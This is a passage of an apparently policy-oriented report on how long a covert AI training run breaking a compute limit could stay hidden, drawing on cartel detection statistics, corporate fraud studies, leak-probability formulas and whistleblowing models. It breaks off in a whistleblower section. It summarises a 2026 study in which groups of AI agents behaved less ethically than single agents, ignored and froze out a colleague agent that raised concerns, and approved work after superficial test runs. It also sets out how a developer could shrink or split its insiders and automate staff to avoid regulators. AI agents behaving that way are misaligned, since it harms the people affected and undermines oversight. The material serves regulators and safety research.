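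In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published an essay, *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed outside evaluators working inside the companies, industry coordination on the pace of progress, and cooperation between governments. Anthropic committed to the evaluators without waiting for anyone else. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, agreed with the call and promised to match that commitment, according to the news agency ANI. Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, and pointed out that Meta had delayed a model on its own over safety and security concerns.

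Developers that ask for a coordinated slowdown presumably expect to fall behind if they slow down alone. A cap on everyone would remove that fear if each developer believed the others were complying. But that belief would also make cheating more tempting, because a firm that secretly exceeded the cap while its rivals complied would gain a larger lead than it could in an open race. If developers suspected one another, they would have a defensive reason to cheat. Credible inspections help with both problems because they reassure honest firms and make cheating riskier.

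The sequence at Hino could also occur with training compute, mainly near the limit. Suppose a team expects its run to finish just under the limit, but the model turns out worse than planned and the release date is fixed. Someone decides that a few weeks of extra training belong to a separate experiment and need not count. The next team then plans from the understated total. A regulator can make this less likely by defining exactly which computation counts. Senior managers would have to approve the chips and money for a run ten times over the limit, so Becker's calculation probably explains violations of that size better than the Hino sequence does.

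Some pressures discourage rule-breaking. Many AI researchers believe that the technology could be catastrophic, and they may refuse to work on an illegal training run. Most diesel engineers did not see nitrogen oxides that way. But strong beliefs do not always set staff against management. In November 2023, more than 700 of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave after the board dismissed chief executive Sam Altman, and he returned within days. Researchers who believe that their own company is the safest developer could even see breaking the rules as the responsible choice.

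Company leaders also hear bad news at least some of the time, since OpenAI twice interrupted its frontier training in 2026 over safety. Public commitments make lying riskier if outsiders can check them, and an evaluator who works inside the company is harder to deceive than someone who reads its safety reports. But a company can easily withdraw a voluntary commitment, as Anthropic did when it dropped its pledge. Legal liability lasts longer, but no developer is liable for the size of a training run until there is a cap on it.

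### Groups of AI agents

Developers increasingly give parts of their own engineering to AI agents, so the staff on a future training run may include agents. Shen, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents*, tested whether groups of agents behave as well as a single agent. Most of the researchers work at Anthropic, and their main experiments used its model Claude Opus 4.1.

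The experiment used 12 tasks in which a business goal conflicted with ethics. Ten were consultancy assignments, such as raising a regional bank's profits, and were modelled on cases that US federal agencies had brought against companies. The other two were software tasks. In one, agents wrote a program that decided which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Treatment cost eight times as much as discharge.

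On average, groups did better than single agents on the business goal and worse on ethics. For the consultancy tasks, ethics meant following the principles that Anthropic publishes for its models. Single agents' consultancy proposals scored 2.92 points higher for ethics than groups' proposals on a seven-point scale. Part of the gap arose because single agents refused more often, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. An AI model did the grading, so the researchers also had people rate 74 of the proposals. These raters gave single agents 0.72 and groups 0.38 on a scale from 0 to 1.

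The transcripts resemble the Japanese investigations in places. A manager agent split the work into small pieces, and agents with a narrow job, such as making a financial projection, tended not to consider the ethics of the whole project. When an agent raised a concern by email, others ignored the concern and then stopped writing to that agent. In the software team, reviewers often approved a colleague's work after running the existing tests, without checking whether it conflicted with their own work.

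The effect depends heavily on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap almost disappeared in the consultancy and sepsis tasks but stayed the same size in a news recommendation task. Two OpenAI models showed little consistent difference between groups and single agents. Shen and colleagues chose tasks that would bring out a conflict, so the results do not show how often groups of agents misbehave in ordinary work. No task involved a limit on training or an attempt to mislead a regulator. An agent that handled one piece of an illegal run might not recognize that the run was illegal, and the experiments did not test what it would do if it knew.

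## Statistical estimates of how long violations last and how many go undetected

Court records show how long particular firms hid a violation, but estimating how long violations usually last requires many cases with known dates. The largest collection of such cases comes from price-fixing cartels, which are groups of competing firms that secretly agree on prices or divide up customers. American and European authorities have convicted hundreds of cartels since the 1960s. Economists have used the dates to estimate an exposure rate, the chance per unit of time that a still-hidden violation comes to light. Estimating how many violations are never found is much harder, and the best-known attempt relies on the sudden collapse of an accounting firm.

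### From dates to an exposure rate

Suppose investigators uncover five violations that had lasted 2, 3, 5, 6 and 9 years, a total of 25 years of concealment. Dividing the five exposures by 25 years gives an exposure rate of 20 per cent a year. Dividing 1 by the average duration, five years, gives the same rate.

The calculation also works in reverse. If a violation has a 15 per cent chance of exposure each year, then

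expected duration = 1 ÷ 0.15 ≈ 6.7 years

Individual violations vary widely around that average. The chance that one is still hidden after n years is 0.85ⁿ, which is 52 per cent after four years and 20 per cent after ten. About half come to light within four years, but a minority last long enough to raise the average to 6.7 years.

This method assumes that the exposure rate stays the same however old the violation is. *Probability of Cartel Detection* (Galano and García Oré, 2026) describes a formula that lets the rate rise or fall with age. The rate could rise as evidence and former employees accumulate, or appear to fall because careless firms are caught first. Suppose half of all violators are careless and face a 30 per cent risk of exposure each year, while the other half face 5 per cent. The average risk in the first year is 17.5 per cent. After ten years almost all the careless firms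 have been caught, and the average risk for those still hidden is about 6 per cent, although no single firm's risk has changed.

The estimates also rely on uncertain start dates. A cartel's official start is usually the earliest date for which there is evidence, or a date the firms negotiated with the authority. The true start is probably earlier, as it was at Tokyo Electric, so recorded durations tend to be too short and estimated rates too high.

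### Estimates from price-fixing cartels

Bryant and Eckard (1991) produced the first widely used estimate in *Price Fixing*. They studied 184 cartels that the US Department of Justice had successfully prosecuted between 1961 and 1988, and assumed that new cartels form at random and that each existing one has a constant chance of ending. From how long these cartels lasted, they estimated that federal authorities had at most a 13 to 17 per cent chance of indicting a given cartel in any year. Combe, Monnier and Legal (2008), in *Cartels*, applied the same model to cartels that the European Commission had convicted since 1969, and got about 13 per cent.

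Later researchers have applied the model to smaller countries. García-Verdugo, Merino and Martín (2019), in *Probability of cartel detection in Spain*, estimated the probability of detection at 10.7 per cent, and Galano and García Oré estimated it at 18 to 31 per cent for Peru. Harrington and Wei, in *What Can the Duration of Discovered Cartels Tell Us About the Duration*, reanalysed the American data with a more general model. The last column of the table is 1 divided by the rate.

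| Study | Sample | Rate per year | Average duration |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bryant and Eckard | 184 US cartels, convicted 1961–88 | 13–17% | 6–8 years |
| Combe and colleagues | 86 European cartels, convicted 1969–2007 | about 13% | 8 years |
| García-Verdugo and colleagues | Spanish cartels, detected 2011–18 | 10.7% | 9 years |
| Galano and García Oré | Peruvian cartels, sanctioned since 1992 | 18–31% | 3–6 years |
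| Harrington and Wei | 224 US cartels, formed 1960–85 | 17% | 6 years |

The economists Margaret Levenstein and Valerie Suslow reviewed many such studies in 2006, and most of the average durations were between five and seven years. This range is fairly narrow for samples from different countries and decades, but the studies share a method, so any error in it would affect them all.

These rates matter for penalties because, under Becker's rule, a fine has to be larger when detection is less likely. Peru's competition authority sets fines on this principle, and its 2013 guidelines recommended assuming a 41 to 60 per cent chance of detection. Galano and García Oré found no explanation of where those numbers came from. At 25 per cent, the midpoint of their own estimate, fines would have to be about twice as large.

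### What "13 to 17 per cent a year" measures

People often quote the American estimate as if it were the share of cartels that get caught. One law article stated that only about 13 to 17 per cent of cartels in the United States are detected. But a yearly risk adds up. At 15 per cent a year, a cartel that kept going would have an 80 per cent chance of exposure within ten years. In 2014 a group of economists and professors told an American appeals court that more than two-thirds of conspiracies go undetected, citing Bryant and Eckard and the European study. Harrington and Wei show that this doesn't follow from the data either. (Harrington admits that he had misread the estimate in his own earlier work.)

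The difficulty is that a cartel can end in two ways. An authority may discover it, or it may collapse because the members cheat one another or the market changes. The durations of convicted cartels reveal how quickly cartels end, but they can't separate the two causes. If k is the yearly chance of collapse and q the yearly chance of discovery, then

chance of ending in a year = k + q − kq

Many combinations of k and q give the same total. The next table uses a total of 15 per cent and Harrington and Wei's formula for the share of cartels that escape discovery. It assumes that an authority is as likely to discover a cartel in the year it collapses as in any earlier year, and never discovers it afterwards.

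| Chance of collapse per year | Chance of discovery per year | Share never discovered |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 15% | 0% |
| 5% | 10.5% | 30% |
| 10% | 5.6% | 63% |
| 14% | 1.2% | 92% |

In all four rows, the convicted cartels would have lasted 6.7 years on average, so a researcher with only their dates could not tell whether the authorities were catching every cartel or fewer than one in ten. The 13 to 17 per cent figure is therefore an upper limit on the chance of discovery, and the chance equals that limit only for a cartel that would never have collapsed by itself.

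Some data sets record whether a cartel was still active when the authorities found it. Levenstein and Suslow used such information in a 2011 study of international cartels to separate those that authorities broke up from those that collapsed on their own. The distinction can still be unclear. If a customer complains, the members may panic and stop before the formal investigation begins, and the cartel would then be recorded as having collapsed on its own even though the complaint ended it.

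### When caught cartels resemble the rest

All of these durations come from cartels that were eventually caught, so they may not apply to undetected ones. Bryant and Eckard thought undetected cartels probably last longer, since nobody interrupts them. Levenstein and Suslow suspected that undetected cartels are shorter-lived, because a cartel that forms and falls apart within months may never attract attention.

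Harrington and Wei found that the average duration of caught cartels need not differ from the average for all cartels. If every cartel faces the same chance of collapse and the same chance of discovery, the authorities catch the same fraction of young cartels as of old ones. The caught cartels are then in effect a random sample, even though discovery shortens their lives.

The average duration of cartels in court files is biased when cartels differ in how easily they are discovered or how likely they are to collapse. Easily discovered cartels are overrepresented in the files, and because discovery ends them early, they lower the average. Cartels prone to collapse tend to end before anyone discovers them, so the files contain mostly stable, long-lived cartels, which raises the average. Both kinds of difference exist in practice, and the resulting errors partly cancel out.

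To estimate the net error, Harrington and Wei used 224 American cartels that formed between 1960 and 1985 and lasted 5.8 years on average. They calculated which combinations of collapse and discovery risks could plausibly have produced those durations. The average for caught cartels was at most about 10 per cent too high or 15 per cent too low, so the true average for all cartels was between 5.3 and 6.8 years.

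This reassuring result depends partly on what the economists ruled out beforehand. They assumed that the average chance of discovery was at least 2.5 per cent a year, and they excluded any mixture with a substantial group of cartels that face almost no risk of either discovery or collapse. With such a group, the average duration would be infinite. One of the hypothetical cases at the start, in which 70 of 100 violators carry on indefinitely, is close to what they excluded. Their estimate accounts for moderate differences between cartels but not for a nearly undetectable minority.

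They also analysed cartels that formed from 1985 to 2004 but learned almost nothing, because their data ended in 2004. A cartel that formed in 2002 could appear only if it had lasted three years or less. Any new offence creates the same problem, because investigators can find only short violations in the first years after a law takes effect. Averaging the lengths of those violations will underestimate how long concealment lasts.

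Legal cartels provide a rough check on how often cartels collapse on their own. Finland allowed cartels for decades and kept a register of them. Harrington and Wei cite an estimate that Finnish manufacturing cartels ended at a rate of 4 per cent a year between 1951 and 1990, which implies an average life of 25 years. If illegal American cartels collapsed equally rarely, discovery would account for about 14 of the 17 percentage points, and only a fifth would escape discovery. But an illegal cartel has to meet in secret and can't put its rules in an open contract, so it probably collapses more often than a legal one.

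Changes in enforcement make the averages even harder to interpret. Harrington and Chang (2009), in *Birth and Death of Cartels*, point out that a policy can affect how many cartels form as well as how many the authorities discover. If stricter enforcement discourages fragile cartels from forming, those that remain are more durable, and the average duration of caught cartels could rise because enforcement had improved.

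### Firms caught more than once

*A tip of the iceberg* (Ormosi, 2011) used capture-recapture, a method from ecology, instead of durations. In the simplest version, a biologist catches 100 fish from a lake, marks them and puts them back. If a later catch of 50 fish includes 10 marked ones, about a fifth of the lake's fish are marked, so the lake holds about 500.

Colluding companies are harder to count than fish in a closed lake because they can stop colluding, go out of business or get better at hiding. Ormosi therefore used a version of the method that follows only firms already caught once. If the European Commission catches a firm in 1990 and again in 1998, the model assumes the firm could have been caught in any year between, so each year without a capture lowers the estimated probability of detection. The data covered 110 cases and 492 firms up to 2005, including 94 repeat offenders.

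The estimated chance of detection was below 20 per cent in all but three years and often below 10 per cent. Ormosi later extended the data to 588 firms and to 2009, and García-Verdugo and colleagues summarise the published result as usually between 10 and 20 per cent. The 2011 paper concludes that less than a fifth of all cartels are discovered, but its estimates are yearly probabilities, so it seems to make the same mistake of treating an annual rate as a total share.

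The method allows the detection rate to change from year to year, but it can't cover firms that have never been caught. Ormosi therefore regards the estimates as upper limits, since those firms are presumably harder to catch. The estimates could also be too low. García-Verdugo and colleagues report a criticism by Park and others that the model does not allow firms to move temporarily between collusion and honest competition. If a firm stopped colluding from 1991 to 1996 and then resumed, the model would count those years as failures of detection and underestimate the detection rate.

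### What happened to Arthur Andersen's clients

To estimate the undetected share directly, researchers need a group of firms that suddenly came under much closer scrutiny than usual. In their 2023 paper *How Pervasive Is Corporate Fraud?*, Alexander Dyck, Adair Morse and Luigi Zingales used the former clients of Arthur Andersen, then one of the world's five largest accounting firms. Andersen had audited Enron, the energy company whose accounting fraud came to light in 2001. It stopped auditing public companies in 2002, after prosecutors charged it over the destruction of Enron documents. All its clients had to find new auditors, whether or not they had done anything wrong.

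A new auditor has good reason to look for old problems, because it will be blamed for any it misses. Investors and journalists were also watching Andersen's former clients closely. Dyck and colleagues compared the amount of fraud detected at these companies with the amount detected at companies that had always used other auditors. If both groups had committed fraud equally often, the extra scrutiny must explain the difference.

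Suppose, using invented numbers, that fraud surfaces at 6 in 100 former Andersen clients and at 2 in 100 other companies. If the extra scrutiny found every fraud, the true rate is 6 in 100 for both groups, and ordinary scrutiny finds only a third of frauds. Dyck and colleagues estimated the same share from the real data, and so concluded that two-thirds of corporate fraud goes undetected in normal times. They also concluded that about 10 per cent of large American public companies commit securities fraud in an average year, with a margin of error from 7 to 14 per cent.

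The inference depends on the assumption that Andersen's clients were typical. Dyck and colleagues looked at earlier years and found no sign that these companies had been worse than others. But a lenient auditor would also have kept its clients' earlier frauds from surfacing, so a clean record is weak evidence that they were typical. If Andersen's clients had committed fraud one and a half times as often as other companies, then under the same invented numbers ordinary scrutiny would find half of all fraud. Suspicion can also produce false allegations, or lead a nervous new auditor to correct accounts that Andersen had honestly considered acceptable. Both would make the hidden share look larger than it is.

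The other main assumption is that the new auditors found every fraud, and an error here would have the opposite effect. If they found only two-thirds of the frauds, the true rate in the example would be 9 in 100, and ordinary scrutiny would find 22 per cent of them. Dyck and colleagues therefore call their estimate of the undetected share a lower bound, but this holds only if the two groups were alike. The estimate also depends on one event more than twenty years ago, before American law tightened the rules for auditors.

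Davies and Ormosi reached a similar proportion for cartels by simulation, estimating that undetected cartels do at least twice as much harm as detected ones. Because the estimate measures harm in money, a few large hidden cartels could account for it even if most cartels were caught.

### Theft from employers

The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners, a professional body for investigators, surveys its members about cases they have worked on. The 2024 edition of its *Report to the Nations* covered 1,921 cases from 138 countries and territories. The median fraud lasted 12 months before detection. Tips exposed 43 per cent of the cases, about three times as many as internal audits, and employees supplied just over half of the tips.

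A year is much shorter than the cartel estimates, even after allowing for the difference between a median and an average. At 15 per cent a year, the median cartel would last a little over four years. However, about nine in ten of the survey's cases involved someone stealing or misusing the employer's assets, and only 5 per cent involved false financial statements. An employer wants to catch a thief and can search its own records at any time. But when the company itself benefits from a violation, the people who control the records often want to hide it, as at ZTE.

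The members also choose which cases to report and describe only frauds they investigated. The survey can therefore show how thefts were detected, but not how many thefts employers missed.

### Which sample is closest to a hidden technical project

If 15 per cent of hidden violations were discovered each year, 23 per cent would still be hidden after nine years, the length of Volkswagen's conspiracy. By that estimate, Volkswagen's concealment was long but not extraordinary, and ZTE's first concealment, at 26 months, was fairly short. The Japanese test scandals fit the estimate less well. Only 7 per cent of violations would stay hidden for 16 years, about as long as Hino's fuel-economy fraud lasted, and fewer than 1 in 200 would stay hidden for 34 years, the age of Daihatsu's oldest irregularity. Perhaps falsified tests are harder to discover than cartels. But these cases became well known partly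 because of their size and duration, so they can't show whether that is true.

A cartel should in some ways be easier to expose than a secret project inside one firm, because its members are rivals who may betray one another and its customers lose money and have a reason to complain. But a few sales managers can run a cartel by telephone with little equipment, while a large technical project generates purchase orders and electricity bills and needs a staff of specialists.

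The kind of corporate fraud that Dyck and colleagues studied is closer to covert AI training in how it is organised. One company commits the violation, managers usually know about it, and ordinary employees produce the false records. However, public companies must submit their accounts to an outside auditor every year, and inflated profits eventually show up as a cash shortfall. An engineering project that breaks a limit on its size produces no comparable shortfall, and no outsider checks its figures unless the law requires an audit.

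The Andersen study is the most relevant evidence on how many violations a single firm might commit undetected, though it measures fraud under yearly audits. The cartel studies have the best data on how long violations last when firms commit them for their own benefit. Their rate of 10 to 20 per cent a year is a reasonable starting point for a hidden project that continues for years, although it includes cartels that collapsed by themselves. Neither group of studies includes a project that finishes within months and leaves the firm with a product it can keep using.

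## Models of how the number of insiders affects a secret

The cartel studies estimate an average exposure rate without accounting for how many people share a secret. *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs* (Grimes, 2016) gives a formula in which the rate depends on the number of insiders. Grimes, a physicist, wanted to show that a hoax on the scale of a faked moon landing could not have stayed secret. Newspapers reported the formula widely, and critics soon found errors in it.

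### Grimes's formula and its two leak rates

Grimes assumes that each insider has the same small chance, p, of giving the secret away in any year, deliberately or by accident. A single leak is enough to expose it, and outsiders never discover it by themselves. If N people know, the chance that they all stay silent for a year is (1 − p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. He uses this as the exposure rate. The chance that the secret has come out after t years is then

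L = 1 − exp(−t(1 − (1 − p)ᴺ))

where exp is the exponential function. He estimated p from three secrets that came out. The US National Security Agency (NSA) collected internet users' data through a programme called PRISM until Edward Snowden, a contractor, revealed it in 2013. In the Tuskegee study, American health officials withheld penicillin from Black men with syphilis. At the FBI's laboratory, analysts gave misleading forensic evidence in court.

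| Secret | People counted | Years hidden | Estimated p per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| PRISM | 30,000 | 6 | 4.09 in a million |
| Tuskegee study | 6,700 | 25 | 4.20 in a million |
| FBI laboratory | 500 | 6 | 245 in a million |

Grimes got these values by assuming that the chance of exposure had reached 50 per cent by the time each secret came out, and solving the formula for p. His head counts are deliberately too high. He counted the NSA's entire staff of 30,000 and all 6,700 present-day officers of the US Public Health Service. Spreading one leak over more people gives a smaller p, which makes secrets look easier to keep. Enormous hoaxes that fail even at this low p would fail sooner at a realistic one.

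The next table shows the chance of exposure within five years, at the lowest and highest values, for groups of a size that a company might have.

| Insiders | p = 4.09 in a million | p = 245 in a million |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 0.1% | 6% |
| 500 | 1% | 44% |
| 2,000 | 4% | 86% |

The choice of p matters more than the number of insiders. At the lower value, 1,000 people would have an even chance of keeping a secret for about 170 years. Grimes still concludes that conspiracies of 1,000 or more people "quickly become untenable" because he sets the limit at a 5 per cent risk of exposure. About 1,250 people would reach that limit in ten years, but a regulator could not rely on so small a chance of hearing about a violation.

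The lower value is also a rate per employee, since most of the people counted in it knew nothing about PRISM. *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (Robbins, 2017) suggests that the true number of insiders could have been in the hundreds or even the tens. If 300 people knew, p would be 409 in a million, higher than the FBI value. Multiplying the lower value by a count of real insiders will therefore underestimate the risk of a leak, and it would be more consistent to multiply it by the company's whole staff.

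### What three exposed secrets can establish

Three cases are too few for a reliable estimate. Even if a secret has a constant exposure rate, a single secret that lasted six years is consistent with any rate from about 0.4 to 61 per cent a year, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. All three also come from American government bodies. Robbins notes that two of the cases were in law enforcement or security, where secrecy is part of the job, and that none was a small conspiracy of 10 or 20 people.

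Grimes's start dates are also debatable. He starts the Tuskegee count in 1947, when penicillin had become available. Hagen (2022) objects in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?* that health officials had been deceiving the men since 1932, so the secret lasted 40 years. Using that date would cut the Tuskegee value of p to about 2.6 in a million. For the FBI laboratory, Grimes counts from 1992, when the chemist Frederic Whitehurst began writing to his superiors about the problems there. Counting from the laboratory's opening in 1932 would lower p roughly tenfold.

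Selection bias pushes the estimate in the other direction. Secrets that came out probably had insiders who were more likely to leak than those of secrets that didn't, which would make p too high. Grimes accepts this but thinks his inflated head counts more than make up for it. That may be true for PRISM, but nobody can measure the bias.

Hagen's strongest objection is to the assumption that one leak is enough. Mark Klein, an AT&T technician, said in 2006 that his company was giving the NSA access to vast amounts of data. Two NSA employees, Thomas Drake and Bill Binney, also disclosed relevant information before Snowden. Snowden had more effect than any of them because he brought proof. At Tuskegee, a group that included a health service employee wrote to the New York Times and the Washington Post, and nothing happened. The p in the formula is therefore the chance of a successful disclosure,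 which depends on what evidence the insider can take out and whether anyone acts on it.

Hagen also discusses a criticism by the philosopher M R. X. Dentith, who points out that Snowden, Whitehurst and Peter Buxtun, who exposed the Tuskegee study, had not taken part in the conspiracies they revealed. But all three worked in or for the institutions concerned and knew enough to expose the secret, so they count as insiders here. The engineer who photographed the pipe on the Caribbean Princess was in a similar position. A company that counts only the people it has let into a secret will miss those who discover it through their work.

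### A ceiling of one leak a year

The formula also contains a mathematical error. The term 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ is a probability, so it can never exceed 1, but Grimes uses it as a rate. The model therefore allows at most one expected leak a year, even with a million insiders, and the chance of exposure in the first year can never exceed 63 per cent. Kloptdatwel's *Lek in samenzweringsuitlekformule* (2016), an article on a Dutch sceptics' website, explains that the correct rate is simply N × p, so that

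L = 1 − exp(−tNp)

For small groups, the two versions of the formula produce nearly the same results. With 2,000 insiders at the higher p, the correction raises the chance of exposure within five years from 86 to 91 per cent. The difference is larger for the hoaxes that Grimes wanted to refute, so his error understated the case against them. For a faked moon landing with 411,000 participants, the chance of exposure reaches 95 per cent after 3.7 years under his formula and after 1.8 years under the correct one.

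A later version of the model shows that the ceiling is arbitrary. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, kept the same term but measured time in weeks, which raised the ceiling to one leak a week. He calculated that a plot involving 2.1 million telecoms employees would have an even chance of exposure within five weeks. Under the yearly formula from 2016, the same plot would take about 36 weeks to reach an even chance of exposure.

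A second error affected secrets whose insiders die or leave over time. In the original paper, the chance that such a secret had already come out rose for some years and then fell. A reader who posted under the name nmrqip (2016), in *Basic mathematical flaw in the methods section*, compared this to dead patients coming back to life. Grimes (2016), in *Correction*, replaced the calculation with one that adds up the risk over time:

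L = 1 − exp(−∫φ(s)ds), taken from 0 to t

where φ(s) is the exposure rate at time s. One of his examples begins with 5,000 insiders and halves their number every ten years. The original curve peaked at 12 per cent after 14 years and then declined. The corrected one keeps rising and levels off at about 30 per cent. His main results did not change, because they assumed a constant number of insiders.

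In a company, the number of people who know usually grows, because people who leave still know the secret and their replacements have to learn it. Suppose a team of 50 replaces ten members a year. After five years 100 people know, and at the higher p the chance of exposure over that period is about 9 per cent, compared with 6 per cent if the number had stayed at 50.

### Volkswagen's insiders stayed silent

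Grimes's model covers only leaks by insiders. At Volkswagen, outsiders' road tests came before any insider's disclosure, and the employee who contradicted the company's account did so only after officials had been asking questions for 17 months.

Someone who overlooked this difference could enter Volkswagen in the formula as a secret that leaked after nine years. With 40 insiders, a round number for the dozens who knew by 2015, p would be about 2,000 in a million, eight times Grimes's highest value. A case in which insiders kept quiet for nearly a decade would then count as evidence that insiders leak secrets.

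Statisticians would treat the Volkswagen case as censored, meaning that something else ended the observation before any insider disclosed the secret. For about eight years, from May 2006 until the road-test results became public in spring 2014, 40 people didn't leak, which gives 320 insider-years without a disclosure. This record can't give a single value for p, but it gives an upper limit of roughly 1 per cent a year, again by the 95 per cent standard. It also lowers any estimate that combines it with other cases. If 40 people at another company had kept a secret for the same time until one of them exposed it, adding Volkswagen would halve the estimate of p.

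Even so, Volkswagen's silence is no evidence of unusual discipline. At 245 in a million, 320 insider-years would produce only 0.08 leaks on average, so the formula predicts silence. It leaves out the outsiders. If q is the yearly rate at which outsiders discover the violation, the formula becomes

L = 1 − exp(−t(Np + q))

With 50 insiders at the higher p, the chance of exposure within five years is 6 per cent without outside detection. If q is 10 per cent a year, the chance rises to 43 per cent, and halving the number of insiders would barely reduce it. A violator with only a few dozen insiders therefore gains little from having fewer if outsiders can already see traces of the violation.

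### Partial knowledge and shared guilt

A manager can also divide the work so that few people understand all of it. Hagen quotes Dentith's point that people can contribute to a conspiracy without realising it. In a training project, one engineer might see the log of a single job while only a few managers add up the total across jobs. N should then count the people who know the limit and could work out the total. But this secrecy is fragile, because an engineer who shares information with colleagues can become an insider without management's knowledge.

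The formula also treats insiders as independent. If 500 people work in teams of ten and each team always decides together, they behave like 50 people, and at the higher p the five-year chance of exposure falls from 44 to 6 per cent. Loyalty can lead team members to decide together, and so can shared guilt, since everyone who took part has something to lose from an investigation. In other groups, the first person to speak might encourage the rest, and leaks would then come in clusters.

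*A Coordination Theory of NHS Whistleblowing Failure* (Ercole, 2026) models shared guilt directly. It tries to explain why staff in Britain's National Health Service who report danger to patients so often fail to get action, despite decades of inquiries and reform. One of its examples is the Countess of Chester Hospital, where consultants raised concerns about deaths of newborn babies. Executives made them enter mediation with the nurse they had reported and apologise to her in writing.

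In Ercole's model, one employee reports a problem to management. Each colleague has a rough idea of how serious it is and decides, without knowing what the others will do, whether to support the report. Management acts only if a large enough share of them do. A colleague supports the report if the problem seems more serious than

θ* = [k + φH + D × s ÷ (1 − s)] ÷ B

Here k is the effort of giving support, φH is the harm a witness can expect from investigators looking into the witness's own conduct, and s is the share of colleagues whose support management requires. D is what a colleague gains by staying silent if management rejects the report. B is the credit a colleague gets for backing a report that proves right, and it grows with the seriousness of the problem.

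Suppose, with invented numbers, that k, D and B are each 1 and φH is 3. If management requires support from half the staff, colleagues speak up about problems with a severity above 5. If it requires 80 per cent, the threshold rises to 8, because each colleague is less confident that enough others will join in. An amnesty that reduced φH to zero would lower the first threshold from 5 to 2 and the second from 8 to 5. The formula does not include protection for the original whistleblower. Ercole therefore argues that job protection can increase the number of reports without increasing the share that management accepts.

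In this model, colleagues can also file complaints against the whistleblower that make the report look malicious. Unlike silence, this leaves documents with the colleagues' names on them. Ercole shows that a high enough risk of later exposure would deter colleagues acting alone, but not an organised group.

These results follow from assumed costs and benefits, and the setting differs from covert training. A hospital's managers may not know whether a report is true, but managers who had ordered an illegal training run would know, so the employee would have to go to a regulator. The regulator would also have to decide whether to believe one person, and it may look for colleagues who can confirm the account. If all of them worked on the run, each would incriminate themselves by confirming it. Every additional insider makes exposure more likely in Grimes's formula, but in Ercole's model a group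 with more guilty members may be less likely to support the one who speaks.

### Who talked to whom in the electrical cartels

The pattern of contacts among insiders also matters. In the 1950s, American makers of heavy electrical equipment secretly fixed prices. According to Geis, in *White Collar Crime*, the defendants in a Philadelphia courtroom on 6 February 1961 included several vice-presidents of General Electric and Westinghouse, the industry's two largest companies. In 1993 the sociologists Wayne Baker and Robert Faulkner reconstructed the communication networks of three of the conspiracies, which covered switchgear, transformers and turbines.

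Open Science ASAP's *Review of “The Social Organization of Conspiracy”* summarises the study's findings. Research on legal organisations suggested that simple, routine work suits a hierarchy and complex work suits a decentralised network, but the conspirators did the opposite. Switchgear and transformer orders were regular and simple, so those two cartels could operate largely without supervision, and they had a layer of people between the top executives and the daily arrangements. The turbine cartel had to make more complex and ambiguous decisions, and its communication was the most centralised.

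These patterns affected who was found guilty. People at the centre of the contacts were the most likely to be convicted, and members of the decentralised cartels were at greater risk than members of the turbine cartel. Top executives were especially exposed in the turbine cartel, where they took part themselves. But convictions depend on whom prosecutors could tie to a conspiracy after its discovery, so they do not show which network would have stayed secret longer.

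Complex work does not always lead to the same structure. Ponce and Roldán (2017), in *How a cartel operates*, found that the graphite electrode cartel was a decentralised network with few contacts among its members, perhaps because its organisers wanted to limit communication for safety. Senior people still took the lead in organising its meetings.

A large training run involves complex decisions that change when, for example, hardware fails or the model stops improving. If a covert run resembled the turbine cartel, senior staff would have to take part regularly and could not plausibly claim ignorance. Investigators would then have good reason to ask for the messages and calendars of the few people coordinating the work.

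### How many people a frontier training run involves

Developers do not publish the number of people who know how much computing power a run used, but they do sometimes credit contributors. Meta's 2024 paper on its Llama 3 models names more than 500 people. The Chinese developer DeepSeek credited about 200 on its V3 model later that year, including people who labelled data or worked on business and compliance. Deciphr's *Pre-Training GPT-4.5*, a summary of an OpenAI podcast, quotes a speaker who said the model took "hundreds of people" and almost all of the company's effort. (Business Insider's report of the podcast attached that remark to the earlier GPT-4.)

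The next table divides such a workforce by what people would know. The numbers are rough guesses that fit the published credits.

| Group | People | What they would know |
|---|---|---|
| Executives and lawyers who approve the run | 5–20 | The total compute and the legal limit |
| Staff who plan and operate the main training | 30–100 | The total compute, and probably the limit |
| Staff who prepare data, build tools or test the model | 100–400 | Their own part, and perhaps enough to infer the rest |
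| Suppliers and data-centre workers | Hundreds | The size of the site, but not what it computes |

If these guesses are right, between 35 and 120 people would almost certainly know that the run broke a limit, and several hundred more might work it out. A covert run would therefore fall between the first two rows of the five-year table. The developer could try to keep the second group small, but the people who operate the training need to know how many chips they are using and for how long.

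Repeating old work takes far fewer people. In the same podcast, an OpenAI researcher guessed that five to ten people could retrain a model at GPT-4's level using what the company had since learned and built. An illegal training run that followed a known method could therefore involve a much smaller team than one that tried to surpass the best existing models. As methods and tools improve, the smallest team that can train a model with a given amount of compute is likely to shrink.

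Automating research could lower the number of insiders further. AI agents already write much of the code at leading developers, and they could take over more of the data preparation, testing and monitoring of a run. If ten people could manage the whole project, the higher p would imply a 1.2 per cent chance of a leak within five years. The true chance might be higher, because each of the ten would understand the entire violation, or lower, because a manager could choose ten especially loyal people. The agents would also leave logs that an insider could copy.

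A project that automated its research would still need workers to install chips and maintain the power supply, and it would still need suppliers, who keep their own records. Most of these people would not know about the violation, so the formula would not count them, but a regulator could still ask them how many chips they had delivered and where.

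## Evidence on who reports wrongdoing and what makes them do so

Insiders differ in how likely they are to expose a secret, though Grimes's formula gives them all the same small chance in any year. A regulator can change some of their reasons for speaking or staying silent, for example by paying for information or forbidding employers to punish people who provide it. Most of the evidence on those reasons comes from people who did speak.

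### Thirty whistleblowers

In *Insights for an AI Whistleblower Office From 30 Case Studies*, Beri and Baker (2026) studied 30 whistleblowing cases to advise governments on an office that would receive and investigate reports about AI companies. They drew the cases at random from two public lists of notable whistleblowers, one on Wikipedia and one from the Government Accountability Project, an American group that supports whistleblowers. The cases date from 1978 to 2020 and span 15 industries. They used interviews and press reports to record each whistleblower's job and motives, and how each was treated.

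Uncertain figures are given as ranges. For example, 17 of the 30 certainly suffered retaliation and three others may have, so the rate of retaliation is 57 to 67 per cent.

| Finding | Share of the 30 whistleblowers |
|---|---|
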